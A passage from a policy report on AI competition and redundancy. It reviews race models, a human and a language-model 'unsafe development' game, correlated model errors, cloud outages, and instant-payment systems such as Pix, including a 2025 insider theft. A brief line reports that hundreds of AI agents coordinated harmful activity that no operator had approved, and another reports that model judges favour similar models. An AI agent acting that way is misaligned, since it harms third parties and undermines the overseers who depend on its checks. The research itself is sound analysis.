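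Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain when a technology is very dangerous, and self-interested firms are least likely to hold back from a moderately dangerous one that does its harm slowly. Public research that moves the safety threshold forward faster makes restraint easier to sustain, but research that only makes it less dangerous to be ahead of the threshold weakens the firms' reason to hold back. Developers in Gan's model respond similarly to better safety research by speeding up.

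Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's rival can see its internal progress. A firm that races during the delay builds a lead that it keeps after the rival finds out. For intermediate hazards, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one makes cheating too tempting. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show how an additional public developer would affect restraint, though one that published its progress as it went would not add to the secrecy.

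### Where the models agree, and why they differ

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, Gan, and Choi and colleagues, developers take more risk when a small lead is worth a lot. This result is the best theoretical support for an interoperability mandate as a safety measure, but the support is indirect because none of the models includes such a mandate. The main exception to the result is a case in Choi and colleagues' model in which nobody wants to go first. Fudenberg and Koh's model complicates the result in a different way, because a firm that suffers more from its rival's progress (a higher β) finds mutual racing less profitable, which makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger.

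Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Armstrong and colleagues all conclude that more developers means more danger, though Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a good deal. They attribute the danger to different causes, which matters for policy. If the danger comes from rivalry, a government could allow many developers and limit how fast they go. If each developer is a separate source of accidents, a speed limit removes only part of the danger, and the number of developers still matters. A concentration cap does badly in either case, though less badly if the developers it creates stay well behind the frontier.

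The models differ most on whether teams take fewer risks when they can see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is. With μ and e at 1, two teams have a 50 percent chance of disaster when they know neither team's capability and a 67 percent chance when they know both. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms need to see each other's progress to hold back. The results differ because of timing. A team that chooses its precautions only once can respond to a close rival only by cutting them, whereas firms that move repeatedly can respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information has opposing effects on risk even within one model. Companies release new AI systems repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's version unless one breakthrough would decide the contest permanently.

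The models also make different assumptions about who bears the losses from a disaster. Gan's developers lose everything in a catastrophe, so a single developer would go slowly. Choi and colleagues' monopolist pays only what it is legally required to, and it releases too early if that amount is too low. Tsoy's travel agencies bear the losses from their small mistakes and compete to avoid them. The monopolist seems closest to a company whose model helps a stranger commit a crime, because both can stay in business after harm that falls mostly on other people.

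## Experiments on racing and on models that fail together

The economic models assume that developers calculate their best choice perfectly, and experiments can test whether people in a race behave that way. Other studies measure how often two AI systems fail at the same moment or make the same mistake, which is relevant to redundancy.

### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes an online game in which each player ran an imaginary company competing with one other. The researchers recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. In every round both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each round also paid points:

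| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. Only a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds that the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The 100 points were worth £2, and players also received a fixed fee of £2.

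In any single round, unsafe development earns more points whatever the rival does. Over a race of nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum setback risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent, so at the two higher levels both do much better by staying safe. But mutual safety is fragile, because a player facing an always-safe rival can finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize with one unsafe round. Even at the 90 percent maximum, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 points to about 99. As in the economic models, a small cut in safety can bring a large gain.

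Players chose unsafe development in 64 percent of decisions at the 10 percent maximum, a level the researchers added only after seeing the first results, and in about 56 percent at both the 60 and 90 percent maximums. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict unsafe play. The similar results at 60 and 90 percent fit poorly with Fudenberg and Koh's result that restraint is easiest to sustain when a technology is very dangerous, although in their model a disaster hits both firms and here a setback hits only the winner.

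The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of whether a player would choose unsafely. In one model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafely in the previous round. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind, but this result is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the model leaves out the player's first move. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with leaders slightly more likely to remain unsafe. This may be partly because players get ahead by making unsafe moves. The researchers turned to all these analyses after their registered predictions had failed, and they describe the results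 as associations rather than causal effects.

### What a game for £2 can show

Strangers with £2 at stake cut corners more than half the time, so doing so evidently doesn't require investors, national rivalry or a large prize. They also tended to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own. If companies behave similarly, a visibly careful developer might make its rivals more careful, which is part of the hope for a public developer. However, every player could see what their rival had just done, and AI companies often can't see what their rivals are doing.

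The experiment doesn't test any of the three policy measures. Every race had two players, so the results aren't evidence about the effects of a new public developer or a cap that increases the number of companies. The winner always took the whole prize, and an interoperability mandate would work by changing that. A version in which the loser kept 40 of the 100 points would come much closer to testing a mandate and would be cheap to run.

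Players also knew the exact chance of a setback and could lose only their own earnings, whereas nobody knows the chance that an advanced AI system will cause a disaster, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Each player had two minutes to decide alone, whereas a company has lawyers, engineers and directors who can object. Their objections and the company's concern for its reputation could make it more cautious than the players, but having billions at stake could make it less cautious.

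### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven commercial language models, with copies of one model running both companies. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors. The models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
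| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

The models followed quite different strategies, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision at the 10 percent maximum and in almost none at 90 percent. That is close to the best strategy for two players who expect to act alike, since mutual racing yields a slightly higher payoff than mutual safety at 10 percent and a far lower one at 90 percent. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level.

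Instructions changed the models' behaviour more than anything else. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Unsafe choices were 50 to 98 percentage points more common with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played, so a language model in this game is a poor stand-in for a human executive. The result matters more for companies that let AI agents make development decisions, because a few words from a manager could determine how careful the agents are.

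Only two models, both small ones from OpenAI, played in races of three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These results don't support the economists' conclusion that more developers means more danger, but they aren't good evidence against it either, because the payoffs in each round changed with the number of companies, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

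It is also unclear how well the seven models that played understood the game, because Pham and colleagues ran their comprehension test on a different model instead, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small one from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. A larger and newer model would probably do better.

People played in more varied ways than any model. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into two. So ten copies of one model act much less like ten independent decision-makers than ten people do, which is a problem for anyone who wants one AI system to back up another.

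### When a second model helps

Suppose each of two models fails on a share p of tasks, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. It is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail on the same tasks. The chance that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that they fail together by coincidence. The most the overlap can be is p, when every failure is shared, so the largest possible excess over coincidence is p − p², or p(1 − p). The correlation ρ is the fraction of that excess which actually occurs. When each model fails 5 percent of the time, the formula gives:

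| Correlation ρ | Both fail | Chance the backup fails when the first model has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

When each model fails 5 percent of the time, an independent backup cuts failures by a factor of 20, but a backup whose failures have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with the first model's doesn't quite halve them. Making both models more accurate doesn't fix this. If each model's failure rate falls to 2.5 percent, joint failures fall to a quarter of their former level when the models are independent, but only to about half when ρ is 0.5. For rare failures, the chance that the backup also fails when the first model does is roughly ρ, so the correlation almost entirely determines how much a backup helps a very reliable system.

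Software engineers met this problem in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each answer. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

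Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Using different agent systems didn't help much. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65 percent of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55 percent of those from different systems.

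Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed the unusual errors but not the common one. However, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including every accepted program from OpenAI's Codex, so choosing a good supplier would have worked better than voting among mediocre ones.

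### How often models make the same mistake

Computer scientists call widespread reliance on one algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. Early concerns were about hiring and lending, where an applicant misjudged by one widely used system may be rejected everywhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends the concern to general-purpose models, because a fault in a model used in health care, finance and education can appear in all three at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that someone is shut out everywhere, and argues that the crop analogy doesn't settle the question.

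Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of tests, where random guessing would give 33 percent. On a second, harder set, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. These results show how often models agree when both are wrong, which matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. They differ from the ρ in the formula, which concerns whether models fail on the same questions.

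A shared maker explains only a little of the agreement. On the harder tests, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than comparable pairs, and two with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. On the other set, being from the same company added 2.2 points. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even when their makers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, so using both would have added almost no variety, though they knew of no public connection between the two.

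Training data is the most obvious possible cause of models failing together, but none of these studies isolates its effect, and many companies don't disclose what they train on. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) suspect that training data and methods have converged, perhaps helped by distillation (training one model on another's answers). They call this an intuition, and it has not been confirmed.

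Some reported correlations overstate how much models share blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But forecasters' errors also correlate because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. Two people who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no flaw except not knowing the future.

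In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a broader objection. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Some questions are harder than others, and models that fail on the hard ones will fail together even if they have nothing else in common. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, using a method that examiners apply to school tests, much of the correlation disappeared and some turned slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own failures, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will be counted as hard. When the sample included only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them seemed to vanish, and it returned as the researchers added other companies' models.

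An example shows what the dispute means for redundancy. Suppose a tenth of tasks are hard, and two models each fail on 41 percent of the hard tasks and 1 percent of the rest, or 5 percent overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both models fail on 1.7 percent of all tasks, which is a correlation of 0.3. The cause of this correlation doesn't matter to a hospital that uses one model as a backup, because the backup is more likely to fail on the tasks where it is needed. It matters a lot to a government deciding whether to pay for another model. A differently built model could remove a shared blind spot, but if the tasks are hard for every model, the money would be better spent on human experts.

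Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models from 20 companies by compressing their written answers together, since texts produced by similar processes should compress better as a pair. They then formed groups of five models that looked as different as possible. Under majority voting, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for groups of equally capable models. The researchers think this reduction of about a tenth is small partly because the models on the market are so alike.

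Similarity also makes AI models less reliable at inspecting one another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, though the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form. A regulator that tests a company's system with a model from the same family would risk the same bias.

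Copies of a single model are even more likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

### Outages in shared services

Some AI failures have nothing to do with what a model has learned. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage disrupted businesses and government agencies around the world (Deutscher, 2026, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*). It affected at least hundreds of thousands of users, including police departments, schools, OpenAI and Anthropic (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, counted it as one of a run of six outages. An organisation that used OpenAI and Anthropic as backups for each other may have had trouble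 with both at once.

Haranas attributes the year's large cloud failures mostly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than sabotage. Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, cites a report by the software company Splunk on company downtime more generally, which attributes 43 percent of incidents to network and IT problems and about 30 percent to security breaches. The report estimates that downtime costs the world's 2,000 largest companies an average of $300 million each a year.

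AI services also fail on their own. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis by Ookla, an internet-measurement company, of US complaints to the outage tracker Downdetector. Ookla counted a day as disrupted when a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Four major AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Part of the rise may reflect growth in the number of users, since more users file more complaints.

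Those figures are encouraging for the use of backups. The other three apps had only 12 disrupted days between them, so all three were working normally on at least 27 of Claude's 39 disrupted days. AI service outages seem to overlap less than AI models' mistakes do, at least when no shared cloud is at fault. A second product from the same company is a weaker safeguard. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, found that OpenAI isolated failures in one service from its others better than Anthropic did.

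### How many suppliers, and which kind

If each supplier is out of service 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, a customer who can switch instantly would be without any service for this many hours a year:

| Share of downtime from a common cause | One supplier | Two suppliers | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 0.9 | less than 0.01 |
| 1% | 88 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 88 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
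| 50% | 88 | 44 | 44 |

When half the downtime has a common cause, a third supplier adds almost nothing. Moving the second supplier to a separate cloud, which cuts the shared portion of downtime from 50 to 10 percent, prevents about 34 hours of downtime a year. Adding a third supplier after that prevents less than one more hour. Two suppliers on separate infrastructure are enough for most purposes. Notebookcheck (2026), a technology news site, advises readers that two subscriptions help only if they "happen to stand on different legs", and recommends a model that runs on the user's own machine as a fallback. Such a model is weaker than the large ones but keeps working during a cloud outage.

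The table assumes that the backup has room for everyone. If ChatGPT failed and all its visitors went to the other six chatbot sites in Momentic's tally, those sites would face 2.3 times their normal traffic, and some would probably fail as well. A company under competitive pressure has little reason to pay for spare computing power for such an emergency. A public computing centre could provide it by pausing research jobs, which may be a better argument for public computing than the prospect of one more chatbot.

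Mistakes need a different arrangement, because a backup helps only if someone notices that the first model was wrong. Both models have to answer every time, at twice the cost, and a person has to review the tasks on which they disagree. If each model fails 5 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.5, both fail on 2.6 percent of tasks. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, as in Kim and colleagues' first set of tests, about 1.6 percent of tasks go wrong unnoticed, compared with 5 percent for one model. The person would review about 6 percent of tasks. Voting without a person takes at least three models, and its benefit depends on how different they are.

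For redundancy, the origin of the models matters more than their number. A public body that adapted a company's open-weight model and ran it on its own computers would protect users well against an outage, but its model would inherit much of the original's knowledge and probably its mistakes and vulnerabilities to attack. A public model built from a different base and run on a different cloud from the leading private models would add more redundancy than several more companies building on the same few bases, but it would also cost far more. Two or three dissimilar suppliers are better than ten similar ones, because every extra supplier also makes misuse more likely.

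## Evidence from public real-time payment systems

Brazil, India and the United States have each built a public or shared system that moves money between banks within seconds. Brazil and India required private companies to connect, while the US system runs alongside a private one. These systems record every payment, so researchers can measure what happened after they launched.

### How an instant payment moves

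A payment between two banks has two parts. *Clearing* is the exchange of information about the payment, and *settlement* is the change in the banks' own accounts that moves the money. In many older systems the two happen at different times. Suppose Ana sends 50 reais to Bruno, who uses another bank. Bruno's bank may learn of the payment at once but receive the money hours later, in a batch with thousands of other payments. If it lets Bruno spend the 50 reais before the money arrives, it is in effect lending to Ana's bank.

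Pix, the instant payment system of Brazil's central bank, closes that gap. Ana's bank checks her identity and balance and sends an order to the central bank, where both banks hold special accounts. The central bank moves 50 reais from her bank's account to that of Bruno's bank, which credits him. Under the rules in Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório Anual do SPI*, no account may fall below zero, and nobody can cancel a payment after settlement. Banks therefore never wait for money from a rival that might fail, but a payment that a criminal tricked Ana into making is also final.

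A public operator mainly adds the accounts used to settle payments. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, points out that a central bank can settle payments without exposing banks to one another's failure. A common standard helps make payment systems interoperable. *Growing Retail Digital Payments* (Copestake, Kirti and Martinez Peria, 2025), a note for the International Monetary Fund, lists three requirements for interoperability. The systems must be able to exchange messages, interpret them in the same way, and agree on each participant's rights and obligations, including what happens when a payment fails.

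### Three designs

Brazil launched Pix in November 2020 and required every bank or payment company with more than 500,000 active customer accounts to join. With the largest banks on the system, the small ones had good reason to follow, and more than 95 percent of banks joined within two months. At the end of 2025, only 39 of the 907 participants were required to take part. Most participants connect to the central bank through another participant. Some of those that hold their own accounts at the central bank connect through an approved technology supplier.

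India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) began in 2016. The National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company regulated by the Reserve Bank of India, runs it. According to BFA Global's *Highlights emerging from India* (2022), public-sector banks own the majority of the company, and membership of UPI is voluntary. UPI separates the app from the bank, so a shopper can use one company's app to pay from an account at any member bank, and the shopkeeper can receive the money through a different company's app. Copestake and colleagues count more than 600 banks and 200 apps on UPI.

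The Federal Reserve opened FedNow in July 2023 as a public option for banks. It competes with Real-Time Payments (RTP), which The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, has run since 2017. The public uses both networks only through banks' own apps. In *FedNow and the Development of U.S. Fast Payments*, Wang and Phan (2026) explain that RTP members must deposit money in a joint account in advance, while FedNow uses each bank's ordinary account at the Federal Reserve, an arrangement that is easier for small banks. The Federal Reserve expects FedNow to recover its full costs over the long run, so it cannot undercut RTP indefinitely.

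| | Pix (Brazil) | UPI (India) | FedNow (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Central bank | Not-for-profit company that banks own | Central bank |
| Joining | Compulsory for large institutions | Voluntary, though the regulator later told closed payment apps to connect | Voluntary |
| Settlement between banks | Immediate | In ten rounds a day | Immediate |
| Where private firms compete | Accounts and apps | Apps | Accounts, apps and a rival network |
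| Payments per person per month | 27 (2023) | 11 (2023) | 0.12 including RTP (early 2026) |

### Whether FedNow split the market

The two American networks can't exchange payments. If Ana's bank belongs only to FedNow and Bruno's only to RTP, she cannot send him an instant payment through either. A bank that belongs to both networks picks whichever one reaches the recipient, which the Federal Reserve calls interoperability by *routing*. With *message exchange*, the operators would instead pass payments to each other, as they already do for slower batch payments such as wages. The Federal Reserve says it is open to this but would need full commitment from the private network's operator. The trade publication Payments Dive reports that there was some laughter at a conference the year after FedNow's launch when the Federal Reserve's payments chief, Mark Gould, said FedNow had been interoperable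 with RTP in a routing sense from the first day.

Wang and Phan's membership figures allow a rough estimate of how serious the split is. In early 2026 FedNow had 1,725 member institutions and RTP had 1,193, with 837 in both. The two networks therefore had 2,081 distinct members, of which 888 were only on FedNow and 356 only on RTP. Of the roughly 2.16 million possible pairs of members, about 316,000, or 15 percent, combine a FedNow-only member with an RTP-only member and so cannot pay each other over either network. RTP's members alone would form only 711,000 pairs, so FedNow has multiplied the number of connected pairs by about 2.6, assuming that its members would not otherwise have joined RTP. The estimate counts small credit unions and national banks equally, and it doesn't account for FedNow members that can only receive payments.

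Low use of instant payments in the United States is weak evidence that the split between RTP and FedNow does harm. Wang and Phan attribute the low use mainly to services that already feel instant, such as Zelle and PayPal. Payments Dive reports that joining both networks is expensive for small banks, which may deter some from joining either. It also found that banks joined RTP faster after FedNow opened, as supporters of a public option would predict.

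Separate networks also offer redundancy, which was part of the Federal Reserve's case for building FedNow. The 837 institutions that belong to both networks can switch if one fails. Full interconnection would extend the networks' reach, but it would also let faulty or fraudulent messages pass between them. David Watson, who runs The Clearing House, said he worried less about the message format than about "the warranties, the rules (and) the protections". Networks that exchange payments have to agree on who covers the loss when one of them passes on a fraudulent payment.

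### Effects on competition, fees and access

*Instant Payment Systems and Competition for Deposits* (Sarkisyan, 2023) examines whether Pix weakened Brazil's largest banks. People use Pix more where there are already many banks, so simply comparing places with more and less Pix use would mislead. The paper instead compares municipalities that had eased their pandemic restrictions by September 2020 with those that had not. The municipalities that had eased restrictions had busier economies when Pix arrived in November, so they adopted it faster. If the easing affected bank deposits that month only through Pix, the difference in deposits between the two groups measures the effect of Pix.

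Deposits at small banks rose relative to those at large ones. In a municipality with five equal banks, an extra 1,000 reais of Pix payments would lower the concentration index from 2,000 to about 1,670 within five months, the same effect as the arrival of a sixth equal bank. This seems to be because customers no longer needed a large bank to make easy payments. Small banks responded by paying savers slightly less interest relative to large banks. Sarkisyan still estimates that the average Brazilian gained the equivalent of $380 a quarter, though this figure depends on a model of how people choose banks. The main weakness is the assumption about the pandemic, since places that reopened early may have differed in other ways. *Digital Payments and Monetary Policy* (2026) also concludes, from a separate analysis, that Pix reduced banks' market power.

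Sarkisyan finds that the large banks kept lending after they lost deposits, but funded the loans with money that deposit insurance doesn't cover, which made their funding riskier. A measure that strengthens small competitors can therefore push a large company into taking more risk, as some economic models of the AI race predict for developers.

According to central bank figures, the share of Pix payments between institutions sent by banks fell from 63.5 percent in June 2021 to 44.7 percent in December 2025. Over the same period, the share sent by payment companies, which hold and move customers' money without being banks, rose from 32.7 to 50.2 percent. Pix may not have caused all of this shift, because payment companies were growing anyway.

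The best evidence for an interoperability mandate itself comes from India. A large payment company there at first let its users pay only one another, then connected to UPI after the Reserve Bank of India ordered such systems to become interoperable. In *Integrating Fragmented Networks*, Copestake, Kirti and colleagues (2025) analysed payments on both systems by month and district. They reasoned that linking two networks matters most where users are evenly divided between them. If half a town uses each network, two randomly chosen users can pay each other half the time. If nine in ten use the same network, they can do so 82 percent of the time. Linking the networks raises both figures to 100 percent, so the evenly divided town gains more.

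As predicted, payments over the following year grew much more in districts where users had been more divided, and payments that used only other companies' apps grew as well. Copestake and colleagues estimate that the link raised digital payments in India by more than 50 percent. This national estimate assumes that districts with almost no division gained nothing. They tested the district comparison in several ways, including by using each district's distance from the cities where the company first launched, which it had chosen years before the link.

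Interoperability also made it easier to challenge an early leader. In August 2017 one app had 45 percent of paying users on UPI. A new app entered the next month and won shoppers first, while shopkeepers kept the app they already had. In a closed network, the new app would have had to persuade both groups at once. This is evidence that mandating interoperability can reduce first-mover advantage, at least where that advantage comes from users needing to reach one another.

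New leaders then replaced the old one, and the three largest apps now handle more than 95 percent of payments on the sending side. In half of all UPI payments, the payer and recipient use the same company's app. Some companies issued payment codes that only their own app could scan, until the Reserve Bank of India banned such codes. Apps cannot charge for UPI payments, so many earn money from loans and insurance. Copestake and colleagues suspect that these services make customers reluctant to switch. India has also adopted a limit on any one app's market share.

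The National Payments Corporation launched its public app, BHIM, in late 2016, when few others existed. BHIM at first handled more than half of UPI payments by value, but companies' apps later overtook it. It seems to have helped start the market but not to have kept competitive pressure on it for long, which supports the concern of Vincent and colleagues that public AI must stay competitive to matter.

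Competition improved reliability. Copestake and colleagues measured the share of attempted payments that failed in each app. An app whose failure rate was one percentage point lower in one quarter processed about 4 percent more value in the next, and the largest apps' failure rates fell as they grew. The economic argument for competition is strongest for faults like failed payments, which are obvious to the person paying.

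### Fraud, refunds and outages

Criminals rarely need to break into Pix, because they can persuade people to pay them. Silverguard's *Estudo Golpes com Pix* (2025), from a company that assists scam victims, cites a survey by the pollster Datafolha and the Brazilian Forum on Public Safety. The survey put losses from Pix scams and fake payment slips at 29 billion reais in the year to June 2025. Pix settled payments worth 29.61 trillion reais between institutions in 2025, so the share lost is

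29 billion / 29,610 billion ≈ 0.1 percent

or about 1 real in every 1,000. This is only a rough figure. The survey scales up from what people remember losing, it includes fake slips that victims may have paid in other ways, and the two periods overlap by only six months. The choice of denominator matters even more. About half the value of Pix payments moves between businesses. Individuals send a little under 40 percent of it, and measured against that amount the loss is about 0.25 percent.

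A fraud victim can ask for the money back through the Special Return Mechanism, which the central bank created in 2021. According to Itabira Online, a local news site, the victim disputes the payment, and the victim's bank notifies the recipient's bank within 30 minutes. The recipient's bank freezes the funds while both banks examine the case. They return the money if they confirm the fraud and otherwise release it to the recipient.

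In slides titled *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*, Banco Central do Brasil (2025) reported that the mechanism recovered an average of 9.3 percent of disputed value in 2025. Banks could freeze money only in the first account that received it, and thieves had usually moved it on by then. Victims bear the rest of the loss unless someone else compensates them, so a bank that lets criminals open accounts pays little of the cost itself. Liability is meant to solve this problem in Choi and colleagues' model of AI releases.

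Banco Central do Brasil has relied more on rules about conduct, which its *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2026) lists. Since November 2024, a payment from a phone or computer that the customer has not registered cannot exceed 200 reais, and institutions must block users whom they have confirmed as fraudsters. The central bank also records these users and shares the information with all participants, which no single bank could do. In November 2025 it introduced an improved refund mechanism for optional use, according to its *Fórum Pix* (2025).

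Refunds led to a new kind of fraud, in which criminals used false claims to take money back from shopkeepers. Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir golpes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the central bank extended the time to contest such a refund from 30 to 80 days. The longer window protects honest sellers but leaves honest victims less certain that a refund is final.

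A failure of the central system would affect nearly everyone. Pix settles an average of 13.3 million payments between six and seven in the evening, all through one settlement system. Customers would still have cards, which made up 30 percent of Brazilian payment transactions in the second half of 2025, against 55 percent for Pix, according to Monitor do Mercado's *Pagamentos crescem 14% e somam R$ 68,2 trilhões no Brasil*. Average traffic never falls below a million payments in any hour of the day, according to the central bank, but an average can hide short outages. The central bank also sends scheduled payments through a separate channel so that large batches don't delay people waiting at a till.

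### The theft through C&M Software

The most serious attack on Pix began with C&M Software, a supplier that links financial institutions to the central bank's systems when they have no connection of their own. According to *The Perfect Storm*, an account by LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, someone approached a junior C&M developer in a bar in March 2025. He agreed to sell his login for 5,000 reais, or about $900. In May he ran commands that gave the attackers remote access. On June 11 somebody registered a payment company that later received 45 million reais of the stolen money.

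In the early hours of June 30, the attackers used the credentials of C&M's customers to send hundreds of Pix payments from the institutions' reserve accounts at the central bank. The payments looked legitimate and set off no alerts. Another institution then called an executive at BMP, a financial company among the victims, about a large incoming transfer. The executive found several other unauthorised transfers under way and contacted C&M at five in the morning, according to LACNIC's *Multi-million dollar attack on the Brazilian financial system* (2025). The money went first to small payment companies with weak identity checks, and the attackers then split it up and converted it into cryptocurrency.

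The amount stolen remains uncertain. LACNIC's *Ataque bilionário ao sistema financeiro* (2025) gives the central bank's preliminary estimate as 800 million reais (about $145 million) from eight institutions, but other reports range from 400 million to 3 billion reais. BMP told police that it had lost 541 million reais, and it had recovered 160 million by July 3. BMP told reporters that thieves had accessed its account and those of five other institutions, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyberattack on Brazil Tech Provider Hits Reserve Accounts of Some Financial Institutions* (2025). The theft did not affect ordinary customers' balances.

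bne IntelliNews' *Cyber breach hits Brazil payment firm* (2025) reports that the central bank ordered C&M to cut off the affected institutions' access. This limited the theft, but several institutions that relied on C&M could not process payments until July 3. Federal police opened an investigation on July 2. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025) records that in September the central bank made authorisation compulsory for every payment company in Pix, and then shortened the deadline. Some small companies had previously taken part without authorisation. The central bank's 2026 agenda includes checks on participants' minimum capital and rules for intermediaries, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026).

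A shared system with many participants is likely to include one with weak security. If each of the 907 participants had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having its credentials stolen, the chance of at least one such theft in a year would be about 60 percent. Several institutions that otherwise had little to do with one another depended on C&M, so one corrupt employee there exposed all of them.

The design of Pix also limited the damage. The thieves could reach only institutions that connected through C&M, and they could not take more than the accounts held. The amount stolen, as estimated by the central bank, was about 1 percent of the value that Pix moves in a day. Ordinary scams cost Brazilians roughly 36 times as much in a year.

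### The central bank as operator and supervisor

Brazil's central bank writes the rules for Pix, runs the system that settles payments, and supervises most of the companies that use it. Critics object that the state had no need to step in and that it competes unfairly with companies it regulates. Ragazzo and Caminha, in *Central Banks as Regulators and (also) Operators of Instant Payments Schemes*, defend the bank's role as both regulator and operator. They argue that private firms struggle to agree on a cheap and open system, because each gains from holding out, and that a central bank with no commercial interest can resolve the disagreement.

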